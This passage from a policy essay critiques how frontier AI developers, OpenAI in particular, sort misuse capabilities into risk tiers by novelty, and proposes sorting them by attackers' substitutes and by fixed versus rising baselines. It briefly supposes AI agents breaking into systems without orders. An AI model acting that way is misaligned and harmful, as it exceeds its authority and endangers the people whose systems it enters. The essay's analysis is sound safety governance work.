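Such a list would make ratings more consistent, but they would still depend on how finely it divided the categories. If the company split each method in two, the list would have 72 routes, and some of the added routes would have no recorded incidents. Novices with a known biological weapon would also count as a new route and move to the upper tier, which OpenAI presumably doesn't want. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically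 list the ways people could misuse their systems.

A company could make the split precise by choosing a description and keeping to it, so the split isn't strictly incoherent. But that choice would determine many of the ratings, and OpenAI hasn't made it.

### Whether a vague border is good enough

A defender of the tiers could argue that the distinction is useful even though its border is vague. Drivers turn on their headlights at a sensible time without knowing the exact minute when evening becomes night. Similarly, some attack routes are clearly new, some clearly aren't, and some in the middle are arguable.

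That reply would work if novelty were a single scale, but an attack can be new in its method or in who carries it out. When an amateur blacks out a city as a state once did, the method may be plainly old even though the actor is plainly new, so the case isn't borderline on either scale. Asking whether the attack is new is like asking whether a tall, thin building is bigger than a low, wide one. Measuring the buildings more carefully won't help until someone decides whether to compare height or floor area.

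The reply does work when every reasonable description of an attack leads to the same answer. A better-written phishing message counts as old under all of them, and an attack on a cipher that no one had been able to break would count as new under nearly all. Astra is harder to place because its methods were familiar but it needed far less time and expert help.

A vague border also lets a company choose the rating that suits it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that Anthropic said its old policy had created perverse incentives. Reaching a higher threshold could trigger very costly measures or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that it had reached one. OpenAI still rated Astra Critical, though another company might have rated it High on the same evidence. But one decision is weak evidence of how companies will behave when a rating has more serious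 consequences for them.

### Whether the specific thresholds make the summary irrelevant

A stronger defence is that nobody rates a model using the summary phrase. When OpenAI rated Astra, it listed the two specific conditions for cybersecurity and concluded from its tests that the model met the Critical threshold. It didn't separately ask whether Astra opened an unprecedented pathway. If evaluators use only the specific conditions, an ambiguous summary doesn't affect the rating.

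This seems right about Astra, but it leaves little of the case for the two-tier split. If the conditions alone determine the tier, the tiers don't really separate old routes from new ones, and OpenAI could call them Level 1 and Level 2 without losing anything. In April 2025 OpenAI removed the terms "low" and "medium" from its framework because they had no operational role. By that standard, it could also remove the wording about new vectors.

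The general definitions could still matter when no specific condition fits, as with the weaknesses that AI found in cryptography. They could also guide OpenAI when it revises its thresholds, as it has said it will. OpenAI will need a reason to put a capability in the upper tier, and the framework's reason is "no ready precedent". The specific conditions can also be vague, since OpenAI hasn't said how many systems count as "many".

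### When a known attack does more harm

Suppose criminals succeed with a known kind of attack 100 times a year, and each success causes $30 million in damage, or $3 billion a year in total. If a new model then makes successful attacks a hundred times as common, the damage rises to $300 billion a year.

Another model opens a new route that would cause $300 billion of damage in a single attack. Only 50 groups in the world could use it, one in 100 of them tries in a given year, and one attempt in 50 works. The expected number of successes is

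50 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.01 a year,

or one a century, so the expected damage is $3 billion a year. The known attack adds $297 billion a year, about a hundred times as much. Yet by the general definitions the model behind it is High and the other is Critical, so only the less harmful one needs safeguards during development.

A defender of the tiers can answer that the figures for the new route are guesses. If its chance of success and its damage are both ten times the estimates, its expected harm is also $300 billion a year. Errors that large are quite possible for an attack that has never happened, so a cautious company should add a margin to uncertain estimates. But that doesn't justify ranking every new route above every old one, because some new routes would do little damage even on pessimistic assumptions.

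The tiers could also be based on when safeguards are needed rather than on the amount of harm. A company can watch a known attack grow and then respond, but it may get no second chance with a new one. Safeguards against a new route should therefore be ready before release, but High models also need safeguards by then. OpenAI requires them during development for Critical models, partly in case of theft. But a thief could do at least as much harm with a model that makes a known attack a hundred times as common, so that model needs protection during development too.

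### Four observations that would help

Instead of arguing about descriptions, evaluators could record four facts about an attack. The table shows how easily they could get each one.

| Observation | Where the evidence is good | Where it is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Whether this kind of actor had done it before | Common crimes with police or insurance records | Secret state programmes and abandoned plots |
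| Whether the attack survives removal of the model | Computer tasks that testers can repeat without it | Long projects, and removal of all AI |
| Whether existing defences still work | Attacks on test networks, recorded break-ins | Defences against unknown biological agents |
| Whether attempts rise or only success rates | Frequent attacks that leave records | Rare attacks |

A search of past cases can show that an amateur has done something before, but it can't prove that none has. The answer also depends on how the evaluator defines the kind of actor, so some of the original difficulty returns.

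Removing the model is a better test because a company can run it as an experiment. Testers try to repeat an attack using anything they can find except the model, including rival models. If they succeed in about the same time and at about the same cost, the model added little. Removing every AI model would show what AI as a whole had added, but that test needs people who have never worked with AI, and their number is shrinking.

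Evidence about defences is probably the easiest to get and the most useful. Britain's NCSC has already said that standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of the autumn's attacks. Before releasing a model, a company can also have it attack a well-defended test network. If the defences hold, victims need to install them. Otherwise somebody has to invent new ones, even if the attack method is old.

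A laboratory trial can show that AI raises success rates, but not that more people will attack, because the researchers recruited the participants. Evidence of more attackers has to come from records outside the laboratory. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures show no change, its makers should review it.

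The check works for fraud but barely works for catastrophes. If a type of attack goes from once a century to once a decade, the chance of seeing none in the next five years falls only from 95% to about 60%. Five years without an attack would therefore be weak evidence about which rate was correct.

The four answers can differ for the same attack. A blackout caused by an amateur might be new for that actor and impossible without AI, yet still preventable with the usual repairs. Such an attack is hard to place in one of two tiers, but the electricity company would still know to make those repairs.

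### Dividing by skill, harm or bottleneck

If novelty is a poor basis for the tiers, companies could divide capabilities by the attacker's skill, by expected harm or by the bottleneck that AI removes.

Skill is the easiest of these to test, since researchers can recruit novices and experts and compare how much AI helps each. But they can't learn much from it about how many people want to attack or what damage they would do. Skill is also becoming less informative in hacking, where AI agents can now do much of the work that used to require it.

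Basing the tiers on expected harm would solve the ordering problem, because the hundredfold rise in a known attack would come first, but expected harm is hard to estimate. Laws and international commitments increasingly ask developers to assess severe risks without specifying how, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* concludes that the established methods of other safety-critical industries have limited use for frontier AI. A company could use harm estimates to set its thresholds and then test models only for the capabilities concerned. It would not have to recalculate the harm for every model, but the original estimates could still be wrong.

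Dividing routes by bottleneck shows a company which kind of help to withhold. If nearly all attackers fail at one step, a safeguard on that step is more useful than safeguards on the others, and evaluators can test a model on that step before anyone has completed the route. But bottlenecks change, and if escaping detection is now the hardest part of hacking, a threshold based on finding flaws no longer measures the main obstacle. People may also be wrong about which step is hardest on a route that nobody has completed.

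These divisions measure how much a model helps an attacker or how much harm could follow, but not how much of that harm the developer could prevent by refusing.

### Dividing by substitutes

Criminologists predict displacement by asking how good a blocked offender's alternatives are, and companies could sort AI capabilities the same way. Some capabilities have close substitutes, while others have none, so an attacker who loses access to the model can't carry out the attack.

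Suppose 100 attackers want to use a model that gives each a 30% chance of success, so 30 attacks would succeed. A safeguard then blocks all 100 attackers from using the model. The table shows how many successful attacks the safeguard prevents, depending on how good the next-best tool is.

| Chance of success with the next-best tool | Prevented if everyone switches | Prevented if a fifth give up |
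|---|---|---|
| 27% | 3 | 8 |
| 15% | 15 | 18 |
| 3% | 27 | 28 |
| 0% | 30 | 30 |

If there is a close substitute, most of the attackers who would have succeeded still succeed, and much of the safeguard's benefit comes from people who don't bother to switch. If there is no substitute, the safeguard prevents all 30, but only until another model catches up.

Dividing capabilities by whether the attacker has a close substitute avoids the argument over what counts as the same route. An intelligence service can use its own specialists in place of an AI hacking model, while an amateur may have no close substitute, so the same model can be rated differently for each. The division also covers the hundredfold rise in a known attack. If no other tool offers that scale, the capability has no close substitute, even though every step is old.

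The closeness of substitutes has to be weighed together with the severity of the harm, since a model could be the only one that helps with something minor, such as cheating at a small local lottery. If the harm is severe and attackers have no close substitute, the developer should have strict safeguards and strong protection against theft, starting during development. A thief who published the model would give every other attacker the substitute they lacked. That risk seems a better reason for OpenAI's development rule than novelty is. If the harm is severe but substitutes are close, one company's refusals prevent less of it, and most of the reduction has to come from common standards or better defences.

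*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes something similar for models that anyone can download. Models that surpass the best closed ones would get the most intensive evaluation, outside audits and continuous monitoring after release. Those at the same level would get standard evaluations, and those well below would get lighter checks.

But a closed model that refuses an attacker's request is no substitute for one the attacker can run without safeguards. Suppose the best closed model scores 90 on some dangerous task and reliably refuses to help criminals, while the best open-weight model scores 40. A new open-weight model that scores 65 is well below the frontier, but it is by far the best tool a criminal can use. Reviewers should compare it with the best existing open-weight model as well as the best closed one.

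### When a rival's model counts as a substitute

Companies already make such comparisons when they decide how much protection their models need. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to their competitors' models in this way. They also set out what has to be true if weaker safeguards at one company are not to increase misuse, given that a rival already offers an equally capable model without them:

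- Attackers know about the rival's model.
- They can switch to it with little trouble.
- They gain nothing by using the two models together.

Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. An attacker may know only the most famous chatbot, or lack the hardware to run an open-weight model. Two models may also have different strengths, so that one completes a step the other can't. A rival's model is therefore often a less close substitute than test scores suggest.

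The argument from substitutes covers only misuse, so it can't excuse weak safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour. If one chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a second that does the same harms more people, because those people weren't looking for harm and wouldn't have sought it elsewhere. The same goes for AI agents that break into systems without orders. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

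### Baselines that rise with every release

The most serious objection is that comparing a model with its substitutes could excuse almost any amount of harm. Suppose each new model adds 20% to the expected harm from the best one already available. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds only 20%, but after ten releases the expected harm is more than six times what it was. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this outcome and finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a slippery slope and rejects a baseline that includes every available model, because some widely available ones are already dangerous.

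According to Williams and colleagues, a model meets the critical threshold in Meta's 2025 framework only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies release equally dangerous models, the scenario could occur with either one alone, so neither model meets the threshold. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who becomes ill after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough. Each mine owner can say that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would hold all of them liable.

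Developers can avoid the slope by reporting two comparisons, one with a fixed baseline from before modern AI to judge the overall danger, and one with current substitutes to choose their measures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers already weigh the two approaches against each other. Anthropic has partly adopted both. Its February 2026 policy introduced regular reports on overall and marginal risk, according to Williams and Freund. If a decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

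When overall risk is high and close substitutes exist, companies have reason to act together rather than each relax their safeguards. A company that wants to relax its safeguards should also have to show that the substitute is close. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can usually show this, because companies often can't see a rival's safeguards and struggle to assess even their own models.

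### Ratings that expire and choices nobody sees

A capability with no substitute in March may have a close one by June if another company publishes an open-weight model, so each rating would need an expiry date and a review after every major release. Keeping ratings current would be a nuisance, and companies could sometimes be relying on ratings a few months old. But a tier based on novelty also goes out of date, since a route stops being new once people have used it, and OpenAI's framework has no rule for moving that route to a lower tier.

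Developers also can't easily see what attackers do after a refusal. This matters most when the next-best tool is nearly as good as the one that refused. In the table, when the next-best tool works 27% of the time, a safeguard prevents 3 attacks if everyone switches and 30 if everyone gives up, so a developer has to know which they do. When it works 3% of the time, the safeguard prevents between 27 and 30 attacks whatever they choose.

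Developers could therefore learn a good deal about the gravest attacks without observing attackers, by having test teams attempt harmless versions of the dangerous steps with whatever tools remain available after an AI refuses to help. But if the testers missed a tool that a real attacker would find, the results would overstate how useful the safeguard is. For fraud, companies could discover this mistake by tracking where blocked users went. Too few people attempt attacks with biological weapons for that to work, so the mistake could go unnoticed for years.
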